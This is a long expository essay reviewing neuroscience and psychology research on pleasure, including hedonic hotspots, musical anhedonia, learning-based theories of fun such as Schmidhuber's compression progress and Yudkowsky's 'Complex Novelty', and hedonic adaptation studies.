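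Several hotspots might work together to produce one kind of pleasure. *Can they Feel?*, a paper about patients who may be conscious but unable to respond, gives some evidence that they do. The ventral pallidum hotspot is the only one where damage makes rodents lose normal sensory pleasure, and doctors have reported a similar loss in people with damage there. Activating the nucleus accumbens can increase pleasure, but damage to it may reduce pleasure only slightly. The hotspots therefore look more like a network with one especially important part than like sources of independent pleasures. But lip-licking mostly measures the enjoyment of tastes, so it doesn't show whether a rat's enjoyment of play comes from the same hotspots, let alone whether a person's enjoyment of a proof does.

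There is some evidence from people too. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, and measured their brain activity with functional MRI. They compared the same people's responses with and without the drug. Naloxone reduced the pleasure of looking at erotic pictures more than that of looking at symbols of reward such as money. It also reduced brain activity when the reward arrived, but not while people were anticipating it. This fits the idea that opioids matter more for liking than for wanting. The difference between pictures and money could mean that some pleasures depend on opioids more than others, or only that a symbol of money isn't very pleasant to look at.

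Berridge and Robinson's division has three parts, which is close to muflax's number, but only one of them is pleasure.

### One pleasure system or many?

The liking produced by a meal may be the same as the liking produced by a joke. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, note that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits in people, and suggest that all pleasures share a "common neural currency". They also say that a large, widely distributed system generates wanting, while a smaller set of sites generates liking.

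Many pleasures activate the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. According to *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, activity there increases in proportion to how pleasant people find a stimulus. Researchers have seen reward-related activity there for smells, flavours, pleasant touch and money.

But two pleasures could activate the same region in different ways. To test this, researchers can train a program to tell pleasant from unpleasant experiences of one kind by their patterns of brain activity, then try it on another kind. If it still works, the two kinds must have something in common in the brain. Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues did this in 2014 with people who looked at pictures and tasted liquids. In the orbitofrontal cortex, they found a pattern for pleasantness that held for both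 pictures and tastes, and even from one person to another. They also found patterns specific to each sense, in brain areas more closely involved in vision or taste.

Kragel, Treadway and colleagues (2023), in *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain*, used pattern recognition to build a brain "signature" that distinguishes responses to pleasant stimulation from responses to other kinds. In new data, the signature detected the pleasure of both tastes and humour, and naloxone weakened the signature. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that each kind of fun is completely separate, because a joke and a sweet drink have little else in common.

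Several related studies found some brain activity shared across senses and some specific to one sense. Satpute, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *Involvement of Sensory Regions in Affective Experience*, combined studies of feelings produced through sight, hearing, smell, taste and touch. Some regions, including the amygdala and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, responded across two or more senses, but areas that process a single sense were also active. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* describes a similar mixture for the value people had learned to place on sounds and images.

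A brain signature that detects winning does not necessarily detect pleasure. *A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023) describes a pattern that could distinguish rewarding from negative feedback with 92% accuracy. But the pattern also responded positively when people passively looked at faces with negative expressions, perhaps because they were curious about the faces. Each point in a brain scan also covers a very large number of neurons, so neighbouring groups of neurons could serve different pleasures and be indistinguishable in the scan.

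### People who don't enjoy music

The strongest evidence for separate routes to pleasure comes from people who enjoy other things but not music. Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues found healthy people who weren't depressed and could perceive music normally, but didn't enjoy it. These people gave low pleasure ratings to music that others enjoy, and their bodies showed none of the usual involuntary responses to it, yet they responded normally when they could win money. The researchers called this specific musical anhedonia (anhedonia is an inability to feel pleasure).

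Musical anhedonia seems to come from a weak connection between the brain's auditory and reward areas. *Music Therapy for Reduction of Anhedonia* summarises scans in which people with the condition had less activity in the nucleus accumbens while listening to music, and weaker communication between it and an auditory area on the right side of the brain. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes BW, who had a severe case and unusual wiring between auditory and reward areas on the left. One person can't establish a cause, but wiring between these areas also varied with musical enjoyment in the comparison group.

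In their August 2025 review of this research, *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music*, Mas-Herrero, Robert Zatorre and Josep Marco-Pallarés propose that enjoyment of a particular thing depends both on how well the reward system works overall and on how well it communicates with the brain areas that perceive that thing. If so, there may be other specific anhedonias. Marco-Pallarés suggests in SciTechDaily's *Why some people feel nothing from music* that some people may have a poor connection between reward circuits and the areas that process food.

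*Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, a summary of the review by the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute, says that about 10% of people have very low sensitivity to musical reward. According to *The pleasurable urge to move to music*, earlier studies classified people as having musical anhedonia if they scored in the bottom 10%, meaning 65 or lower, on the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire, which measures this sensitivity. The 10% figure therefore needs some care, because a group defined as the bottom 10% will contain about 10% of people.

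The cut-off doesn't transfer well to other groups either. Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, gave the same questionnaire to 9,169 Swedish twins. The average score was about 71 and the standard deviation about 14. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, around 30% of these twins scored 65 or lower. It's unlikely that so many middle-aged Swedes have the condition. This suggests that musical anhedonia is the low end of a continuous range and not a separate type of brain, though it doesn't cast doubt on severe cases like BW.

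The twin data also suggest that musical enjoyment is largely separate from being easy to please. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.55, compared with 0.24 for fraternal twins. The researchers estimated that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in musical enjoyment among these people. About 70% of that genetic contribution was separate from the genetic influences on both general sensitivity to reward and the ability to perceive music. General sensitivity to reward correlated with musical enjoyment at only 0.29, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation.

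Musical enjoyment may have parts. *The pleasurable urge to move to music* reports that people with musical anhedonia feel as much pleasurable urge to move to music as anyone else. The Barcelona questionnaire covers five aspects of musical reward, including emotional reactions, movement and bonding with other people. Bignardi and colleagues found that a model with one underlying factor fitted the five scores acceptably, but that the genetic influences on the five were partly distinct. So someone could reasonably report either one component or five from the same questionnaire.

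The shared reward system can also fail. *Brain network localization of anhedonia*, a 2026 study, maps anhedonia in general onto a network that includes the insula and the striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. This fits the review's proposal that a fault in the shared system reduces many pleasures, while a fault in one connection reduces only one.

There could be many components if we count the routes to pleasure, perhaps one for every kind of thing that people can separately fail to enjoy, but there may be very few if we count the kinds of liking those routes produce. If all the routes lead to the same liking, a person with musical anhedonia is missing one way of producing pleasure but not a kind of pleasure, and someone acting directly on the brain could produce the same pleasure without music. If music produces a kind of liking that nothing else does, muflax's plan needs another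 component. The existing evidence doesn't rule this out. Someone who has never enjoyed music can't compare it with other pleasures, and brain scans that detect what pleasures have in common could easily miss a small difference in how they feel.

The shared patterns make a small number of components more plausible than introspection alone could. But they come mostly from brief pleasures that researchers can deliver in a scanner, like tastes, pictures and jokes. Whether a long friendship or years of work on a theory produces the same liking is still mostly a guess.

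### How many experiences can a few components make?

Suppose muflax is right and enjoyment has only four components. If a person can tell apart ten levels of each, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000, possible blends at any one moment. The order of blends over time also matters, because a tense scene followed by relief is different from relief followed by tension. There are 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000, or a trillion, possible sequences of three blends. At one minute per blend, going through all 10,000 blends would take about a week without sleep, while going through all the sequences would take about 5.7 million years.

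These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With three levels instead of ten, there are only 81 blends and about 530,000 sequences. Some combinations may also be impossible, as they probably would be if calm and excitement were two of the components. If the levels run from 0 to 9 and these two can't add up to more than 9, 55 of their 100 combinations remain, which leaves 5,500 blends and about 166 billion sequences. That is still far more than anyone could experience, but the blend with all four components at their maximum is no longer possible.

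Colour vision is a real example of this. Most people see every colour in a sunset with only three types of colour receptor, called cones. If each type had 100 distinguishable levels of response, there would be a million combinations. The real number is lower because the cones respond to overlapping ranges of light, so ordinary light can't stimulate the middle type without also stimulating at least one of the others.

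Colour also shows that introspection can mislead us about the number of components. Many people who look for colours that don't seem to be mixtures pick out four (red, yellow, green and blue), but the eye has three types of cone, which nobody can discover just by looking at colours. muflax's search for the basic sensations of enjoyment could similarly find too many or too few.

So enjoyment can be nuanced even if it has only a few components. Even if MixedNuts's enjoyment of the peach was itself rich and particular, it could have come from fewer than five parts. Evidence for premise 1 doesn't show that people who report subtle enjoyments are imagining them.

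But the arithmetic doesn't show that anyone *values* the variety. There are a huge number of possible songs, and muflax still played one of them about 4,000 times in a row. Given 10,000 blends, someone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure will want the best one, while someone who values variety will want to experience many of them, including some that are less pleasant. Both people's brains could have identical components of enjoyment.

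## How much of fun is learning, and can it run out?

Muflax described only one component of enjoyment in any detail, the sensation of enjoying-to-learn. Some people think most fun comes from learning. A game designer who commented on Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* expected most game designers to agree that fun is about learning new skills. In another comment there, Raph Koster is listed among the theorists who reduce the fun of games to learning.

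Koster thinks that games contain patterns and that fun is how it feels to learn them. Noughts and crosses is fun for a child until the child discovers that two careful players always draw. He uses "fun" in a narrow sense that leaves out a lot of what people ordinarily call fun, such as the comfort of playing a familiar game.

If fun is mostly learning, it might be limited because a person could run out of things to learn, regardless of how intense a feeling the brain can produce.

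### Fun as compression

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the most precise version of this view, arguing that people enjoy finding shorter descriptions of what they have experienced. For example, recording a traffic light every second for a year would take millions of entries, but you could instead write down the rule it follows. Someone who discovers the rule has compressed the record, and Schmidhuber thinks the discovery is rewarding in proportion to the number of bits it saves.

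In his account, something is beautiful to you if you can already describe it briefly, and interesting while your description of it is getting shorter. A face can therefore stay beautiful after it stops being interesting.

Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to describe a history h using a model p. In the simplest version of the theory, the reward for improving the model is:

reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

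The old and new models have to be compared on the same history. Suppose your record was 1,000 bits long yesterday. Today's experiences bring it to 1,200 bits under your old model, but you have learned something, and your new model needs only 1,050. If you compared that with yesterday's 1,000, you would seem to have lost 50 bits. Comparing both models on today's history gives the correct reward, 150 bits.

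If learning lets you compress a fixed history from 1,000 bits to 400, the total reward is 600 bits, however long you take. You get all 600 at once if you see the whole pattern immediately, or 100 at a time if you work it out in six equal steps. Learning faster therefore makes the pleasure more intense but shorter.

Pure noise gives no reward. A history of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list, so it still takes about 1,000 bits however hard you study it. Sitting in the dark is also boring, because there is hardly anything to compress. Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, got a reward whenever their predictions were wrong. He later pointed out that such a program could get stuck on noise, where its predictions would always be wrong, and changed the reward to depend on how much the predictions improved.

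The theory fits some everyday experiences. Schmidhuber suggests that the best song to play next is unfamiliar enough to contain something new, but familiar enough that you will soon hear the pattern. He learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, practising in front of a mirror, and noticed an idiotic grin on his face whenever he made progress. His daughter grinned the same way when she first stood up by herself.

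How bits convert into fun is less clear. In one of Schmidhuber's measures, describing the same history twice as fast counts as one bit, so someone who became eight times faster would gain only 3 bits. Yet some people spend years learning to solve a Rubik's Cube a little faster and seem to enjoy it a lot. Schmidhuber admitted that his evidence about people was mostly anecdotal. He proposed experiments to test whether people feel the most reward when their predictions are improving fastest, and whether the reward disappears once the predictions are perfect.

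### When learning has a limit

A fixed history can give only a limited total reward. If the shortest possible description of the 1,000-bit history is 400 bits long, nobody can get more than 600 bits of reward from it.

There is no such limit if there are always new patterns to learn. Suppose each day adds 100 bits of experience, and you discover a new pattern that lets you compress them to 60. You save 40 bits a day, so the total reaches 4,000 after 100 days and keeps growing as long as this continues.

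Learning a pattern is fun only if the pattern is new. The digits of π go on forever and look random, yet a short program can produce all of them. Once you have that program, you would learn nothing from another million digits. The more general a discovery is, the more future experiences it explains in advance, and the less rewarding those experiences will be.

Schmidhuber's figures imply a limit for one human life. He estimates that a brain could store about 100,000 bits of experience a second for 3 billion seconds (roughly 95 years), or 300 trillion bits in total. You can't save more bits than you recorded, unless you forget things and get rewarded for learning them again. At 600 bits per discovery, that limit would still allow 500 billion discoveries, or more than 150 for every second of your life, so you would die long before reaching it.

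### Happiness and surprise

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that happiness depends on how outcomes compare with expectations. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people how happy they were while they made a series of risky choices. Participants' answers depended on what they had recently expected to win and how far the outcomes had differed from that, rather than on their current earnings.

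According to the news site PsyPost, 26 people played for money in the laboratory, and 18,420 others played a version for points on their phones. The same equation predicted happiness in both groups. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a preregistered repeat from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, a later paper that uses the model, gives the equation as:

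Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Here w₀ is the player's baseline mood. CR is a certain reward the player took instead of gambling. EV is the expected value, or average payout, of a gamble the player chose. RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus its expected value. The other weights show how strongly each of these affects the player's mood. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events matter less. If γ is 0.5, the latest event counts in full, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter.

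*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted a slightly extended version of the model to several samples. The model accounted for about two thirds of the variation in happiness in the laboratory and online samples, and just under half in a clinical sample. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in every sample.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on pleasant surprises for fun. Suppose a gamble pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Its expected value is 5, so a win gives a prediction error of +5, a loss gives −5, and the average error is zero. Better odds don't change that average. If the gamble pays 10 with a probability of 80%, you expect 8, so the error is +2 when you win and −8 when you lose, and the average is (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 8) = 0.

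A pessimist can do better for a while. Someone who expects only 3 from the fifty-fifty gamble gets errors of +7 and −3, which average +2. But they will win more than they expect on average, and the advantage disappears once they learn to expect 5. The same is true of any gamble, because an accurate expectation equals the average outcome.

Happiness can still stay above its baseline, because the equation also includes expected values. Suppose w₂ is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, so the weights on past events (1, ½, ¼ and so on) add up to about 2. Over a long run of gambles with an expected value of 5 each, the surprises would cancel out, and the player's happiness would average 0.2 × 5 × 2 = 2 points above baseline.

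*Mood as Representation of Momentum* suggests why people might be built to respond to surprise. If an animal visits many fruit trees after heavy rain and the first few have more fruit than expected, the others probably do too. A good mood could raise the animal's expectations of every tree at once. On this account, a good mood is a sign that things are getting better, so it would fade once expectations had caught up.

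But a pleasant surprise need not teach you anything. When you win a fair coin toss, you get a positive prediction error and learn nothing about the coin. In the gambles Rutledge and colleagues used, players didn't have to learn the odds. Schmidhuber's theory implies that endless coin tosses offer no learning reward, while the happiness equation implies they will keep making you slightly happier or sadder.

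### Winning and learning

Blain and Rutledge (2020) tried to separate learning from reward in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. Their 75 participants repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won. These amounts were random, so there was nothing to learn about them, but players had to work out from experience which car was more likely to win. In one version the same car won 80% of the time throughout, and in another the cars swapped roles every 20 races.

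Players considered the size of the prize when choosing, and usually picked the less likely winner if its larger prize made it the better bet. But after the race, the size of the prize had little effect on how happy they were. Their happiness depended more on whether they had won and how likely they had thought a win was. In the stable version, a model that used surprise about winning explained 50% of the variation in happiness, compared with 38% for a model that also took account of the prize. Blain and Rutledge concluded that how we learn about the world may matter more for how we feel than the rewards we get. They do expect the size of a reward to affect happiness, though, in tasks where people have to learn it.

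The paper's title overstates its results, for three reasons. The simplest is that people may just have liked winning. A model that counted only recent wins and losses explained 57% of the variation in the stable version and 63% in the changing one, about as much as the best model with learned probabilities (58% and 62%).

Also, good news made people happy, and they often felt worst when they had the most to learn. If you think your car has an 80% chance of winning, then with the average learning rate in the stable version, a win would raise your estimate to about 83%, while a loss would lower it to about 67%. The loss changes your estimate four times as much, but average happiness was 34.5 after a loss and 63.8 after a win.

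Players had more to learn when the cars kept swapping roles, and they changed their estimates about three times as fast. But they were less happy, averaging 49.5 compared with 55.0 in the stable version. If learning were the main source of enjoyment, you would expect the opposite. Their worse choices may partly explain the difference, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

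Doing something well may be enjoyable in itself. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, people's happiness depended on both winning money and performing a skilled task well, even though good performance earned them nothing. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone succeeded about 69% of the time. Money and performance together explained 26% of the variation in happiness, compared with 19% for money alone. Players may still have been improving as the task got harder, so the result doesn't show that skill is fun without learning.

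### Choosing what to learn

A better test of Schmidhuber's idea would measure learning progress, the rate at which someone is improving. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues did this in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), using 382 people and four families of cartoon monsters. Players guessed which of two foods each monster liked, then found out whether they were right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. The fourth family's preferences were random, so nobody could learn them.

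After practising with every family, players had 250 turns and could choose any family on each one. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and the rest to choose whatever they liked. They then tried to predict the choices from two numbers: how many of the player's last 15 guesses about a family had been right, and how much the player had improved between the earlier and later of those guesses.

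The two numbers together predicted people's choices better than either did alone, for more than 70% of participants in each group. Following progress also seemed to keep people from wasting time. Among players who mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families they kept getting wrong. In Poli, Meyer and colleagues' *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people also stayed longer with a task while they were making more progress.

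However, people varied widely in how much progress attracted them. On a scale of roughly −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was below 0.1 in both groups, with a standard deviation of over 0.6. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family while they were improving at it. Players who were free to do as they liked spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family, where there was soon nothing left to learn, and those preparing for a test spent 37% of theirs on the random one.

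The models also predicted what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it. Someone can want to keep working on a puzzle without having much fun. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure learning progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that several different calculations could qualify.

### Predicting whether a game will be fun

If fun comes from learning, people should be able to guess how fun a game will be by imagining how much there is to discover in it. In some recent studies, people judged new games, mostly variations on noughts and crosses, before playing them.

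In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), 246 people rated how fun new board games were likely to be. A computer model that simulates quick, shallow play ranked the games in broadly the same order. People tended to prefer large boards, often 10 × 10, on which a player needs four or five in a row, but they gave many 10 × 10 games below-average ratings. Their favourite game had a 5 × 5 board and a rule that anyone who gets three in a row loses.

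*People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games* (2024), an earlier study in the same line of work, found that people's ratings of fun were related to how they expected the games to end. People asked to invent a fun game mostly invented ones they believed were fair.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared people's ratings of 121 games with those of AI language models. Models that answered immediately matched people poorly. For most models that reasoned before answering, the reasoning covered how challenging and strategically rich a game was. People's ratings of some games split into two clusters, so a game that one person expects to enjoy may look dull to another.

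These results are compatible with the learning view, since players soon have nothing left to learn from a game that one side always wins. But a fair game is also more suspenseful and gives both players a reasonable hope of winning. The results are also all guesses about games that people haven't played. People might expect a game to be fun because it looks difficult, then find it tedious after ten minutes.

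### Does learning use up fun?

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives as a computer program and can change what he enjoys. He has studied the brain for 67 years, written more than 300 comic operas and proved new results in mathematics. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 and finds them completely satisfying. Yudkowsky finds this passage horrifying, and in his reply, *Complex Novelty*, he considers whether a mind that lived long enough would run out of better things to do.

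He begins with the worry that learning uses up fun. You might learn from your first Rubik's Cube that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, or that some arrangements are impossible. Your second cube might still be difficult, but it won't be as surprising. You probably won't learn anything as fundamental from a bigger cube, or even a four-dimensional one. The smarter you are, the sooner you will learn everything you can from a puzzle.

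Becoming stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge would be a silly way to keep fun from running out. Yudkowsky points out that a chimpanzee can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube at all. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. As you learn, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible become very hard instead. For example, solving the cube makes it easier to invent group theory, a branch of mathematics that studies symmetry. He thinks people have far more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do, and that a mind that kept getting smarter would have even more.

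The cube is good evidence that solving one problem can spoil similar ones, but weaker evidence that new problems appear fast enough to replace them. Suppose you start with 100 enjoyable problems, and solving one removes three from the list: the problem itself and two others you would no longer learn anything from. If solving it also brings two new problems within reach, the list shrinks by one each time and you run out after solving about 100. With four new problems each time, the list grows by one and you never run out. We can't tell from the story of the cube and group theory which case is more realistic.

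Yudkowsky also argues that a mind with N bits can represent a number of problems that grows like 2 to the power N. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grows only as fast as N squared, he says, there will be far more than anyone could handle. With Schmidhuber's figure of 300 trillion bits for a brain, N squared is about 10²⁹. If only one in 10²⁰ of those problems taught you something new, you would have one lesson for every three seconds of your life. But if the number of separate lessons grows only with the logarithm of N, increasing by one whenever N doubles, there might be about 48. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the rate of growth, and Yudkowsky gives no evidence for a particular rate.

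### The Busy Beaver argument

Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver numbers from mathematics to suggest that deep insights might never run out. They are defined using Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that follow a fixed table of rules, with one set of rules for each of the machine's "states". Some machines eventually stop and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N is the most steps taken by any machine that has N states or fewer and eventually stops. Yudkowsky gives the first four as 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth was conjectured to be 47,176,870 when he wrote, and the sixth has at least 2,880 digits.

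No single program can compute all of these numbers. If you knew the number for machines of some size, you could find out whether any machine of that size would ever stop by running it for that many steps. If it was still going, it would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given machine will stop. Yudkowsky suggests that the record-breaking machines therefore provide something like an endless series of insights, none of which reduces to the earlier ones or to a summary you could learn once. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and admits that a reader might not want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

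One reason to think this argument is weaker than it looks is that an endless series of coin tosses also can't be reduced to its earlier members or to a short summary, and nobody thinks each new toss is a deep insight. To show that fun is endless, Yudkowsky would need to show that the new machines contain patterns that a mind can learn and enjoy. Some may, but the fact that no program can compute the numbers doesn't prove it.

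The other is that the insights might come extremely slowly. At a billion steps a second, the five-state machine would finish in about a twentieth of a second. The six-state one would take a number of seconds at least 2,871 digits long. Mathematicians can sometimes prove how long a machine will run without waiting for it to finish, but no fixed method of proof will work for machines of every size. So the total amount of learning could be unlimited even if there was almost none in any given million years.

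### What the commenters said

Several commenters doubted that novelty would last. One expected people eventually to copy insights directly between brains. An insight would then be new only to the first person who had it, and learning it slowly would feel like pretending. Another thought that after solving enough classes of problem, people might see them all as a single class and find the next problem as dull as the next table leg.

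In a third exchange, a commenter argued that repeated experiences can keep teaching you something if they are partly random, because you can keep refining your estimates of the probabilities. Someone replied that a digital mind with a fixed number of bits would eventually have no room for a more precise estimate. This objection is sound, because a mind with N bits has at most 2^N possible states and must start repeating them if it lives long enough. Yudkowsky could agree, since he expects minds to keep growing, but endless learning would then require endless memory as well as endless problems.

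Others weren't worried about running out, and one proposed erasing some memories to enjoy the same things again. In Schmidhuber's formula, forgetting a pattern makes the description longer, which counts as a loss and cancels the later reward for relearning it. But if forgetting doesn't feel bad, you could gain the same 600 bits as often as you liked. This is close to MixedNuts's button A, which also erased memories.

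Another commenter defended the table legs, arguing that on the 89,402nd you might find something crawling in the wood and have to rethink your theory of table legs. One reader of the novel disputed that Peer had run out of better interests, and thought a program in his mind was choosing his interests at random. If that is right, Peer's story is about what happens when you can choose what to enjoy, and whether boredom is worth keeping is a separate question.

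### Enjoyments that teach nothing

Many people enjoy things that teach them very little. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed making them. Another expected that plenty of people would keep running even if they had no competitions to win and weren't trying to improve. A third complained that Yudkowsky treated insight and fun as the same thing, when insight is only one of the things that can be fun.

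The professor may well learn a little from each bow, since no two pieces of wood are identical, and someone who thinks all fun is learning could use this to explain the professor's enjoyment. But almost any example could be explained away like this. It would be better to measure improvement and enjoyment separately. If all fun is learning, runners whose times stopped improving years ago, and who no longer notice anything new on their route, should get almost no enjoyment from running. If they still enjoy it as much as beginners do, fun must involve something besides learning.

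A hot bath on a cold day is a harder case, and Schmidhuber doesn't try to explain it as learning. He treats the pleasure of warmth as an external reward, one from outside the brain's own learning, and does the same with a song that someone loves because it reminds them of their first kiss. In his full theory, an agent's total reward combines external rewards with rewards for learning, perhaps by adding them. The bath is therefore consistent with his theory, though it is a counterexample to the claim that all enjoyment is learning.

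Learning isn't always enjoyable either. A diagnosis of a serious illness might suddenly explain months of puzzling symptoms, which would save a lot of bits, but few people would call it fun. Schmidhuber could say that the reward for understanding is still there but fear outweighs it. That's possible, but then how much you enjoy an experience depends on more than how much you learn from it.

So the enjoyment of learning is probably a real part of fun, but only one of several. The limits on learning would then apply only to that part, and they would matter most to people who, like MixedNuts, want to keep discovering things. muflax only wanted the sensation, so if something could trigger it without any learning, it wouldn't matter to muflax if new discoveries ran out.

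## What does hedonic adaptation show?

muflax thought it was normal for enjoyment to fade. In *Natural wireheadings*, muflax wrote that lots of experiments in happiness studies show that "set levels adjust ruthlessly". A set level, or set point, is the level of happiness to which a person is said to return after good or bad events. muflax had even taken precautions. As a child, muflax had enjoyed a lot of trashy books, but now rolled their eyes at them and could enjoy only a few authors, such as George R. R. Martin. To stop the same thing happening with food, muflax deliberately didn't learn to cook, so that cheap, simple meals would still taste good.

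muflax was treating two kinds of fading as one. When someone marries or wins the lottery, their happiness may rise for a while and then return to its set point. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, and most of the happiness research muflax had in mind is about it. Satiation is the decline in your enjoyment of one thing as you repeat it. Someone who is sick of anime can take up cycling and be as happy as ever, and a recent widow can be far less happy than before and still like the same songs. Research on lottery winners therefore tells us little about whether a favourite film will go stale.

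### The treadmill theory

The idea of a set point grew out of research on perception. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an "adaptation level", a weighted geometric mean of similar stimuli they have met before (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*). Suppose you have lifted weights of 2, 4 and 8 kilograms, and each lift counts equally. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so a 5-kilogram weight feels a little heavy. If you then lift 32 kilograms, the mean rises to about 6.7, and the 5-kilogram weight feels light.

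In 1971, Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this idea to pleasure. They argued that an experience feels good only if it is better than what you are used to, and that every good experience raises the standard for the next one. You would need ever better experiences just to stay happy, so they called this a hedonic treadmill. They concluded that the happiest adults would be those who had moderately unhappy childhoods and sometimes remembered them.

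muflax's rule about cooking fits a rival theory better. Allen Parducci argued that people compare a new experience with the best and worst they have had, and also consider how many of their past experiences were worse. Suppose you rate your past meals 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Another meal rated 5 is three quarters of the way from the worst to the best. If you then have one superb dinner rated 14, a meal rated 5 is only a quarter of the way up. By Parducci's other measure almost nothing has changed, since the meal still beats half of your past meals, compared with three fifths before. How much harm the superb dinner does depends on which measure matters more, and muflax was betting on the first.

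In at least one theory of adaptation, a lasting pleasure weakens but doesn't disappear. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that a pleasure peaks soon after its cause appears, then settles at a lower but still pleasant level while the cause remains. When the cause goes away, an opposite feeling replaces it for a while. A couple on an early date might be ecstatic at first, happy after a few hours, and miserable for a time once they part.

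### Lottery winners and accident victims

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) is the most famous test of the treadmill theory. The researchers compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who hadn't won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that ordinary pleasures would seem weak compared with the thrill of winning.

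The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, but people often remember the study as showing that neither money nor paralysis affects happiness. According to Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on a psychology blog, an influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener helped to spread this version. Diener and two colleagues later re-examined the figures and found that the gap between the two groups was about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

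The study also couldn't have shown adaptation, because the researchers measured each person's happiness only once. A score of 3 could belong to someone who fell to 1 after the accident and has been recovering since, or to someone who fell from 4 to 3 and will stay there. The researchers did ask people how happy they had been in the past, but these memories are a poor substitute for measuring happiness at the time. The accident victims rated their past happiness much higher than the other groups rated theirs, perhaps because their old lives now looked better to them.

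### Following people over time

To observe adaptation, researchers need to measure the same people before and after an event. National panel studies, which interview thousands of people again and again over many years, make this possible. Using such studies and other evidence, Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, proposed five changes to the theory:

- Most people's set points are above neutral. In about three quarters of the samples Diener had reviewed, people reported more pleasant emotion than unpleasant emotion.
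- Set points differ from person to person, partly for genetic reasons.
- One person can have several set points, because pleasant emotions, unpleasant emotions and satisfaction with life can move in different directions.
- Set points can change.
- People adapt to the same event by different amounts.

The fourth change most weakens the case for muflax's word "ruthlessly". In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people had a significantly different level of life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had changed by about two standard deviations or more. Most people were fairly stable, but for some that may be because their job, health and marriage stayed the same and they had little to adapt to.

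How long a change lasts depends a lot on the event. The table gives average results from panel studies, as described by Diener and colleagues and by the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*.

| Event | Average change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage | rose around the wedding, then returned to its earlier level within a couple of years |
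| Death of a spouse | fell, then recovered almost completely over about eight years |
| Divorce | changed for a long time |
| Losing a job | fell for a long time |
| Disability | fell by 1.2 standard deviations in people certified as fully disabled, with very little recovery over about seven years |

These averages can hide large differences between people. Suppose that five years after their weddings, half of a group are one point happier than before and the other half are one point less happy. The average is back where it started, though nobody has adapted. Something like this may happen in real marriages. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) used data on over 24,000 people across 15 years. They found that satisfaction moved back towards its baseline on average after changes in marital status, but individuals differed substantially.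 It is hard to predict who will adapt. In a British panel study by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, personality traits did not consistently affect how people's satisfaction changed after stressful events.

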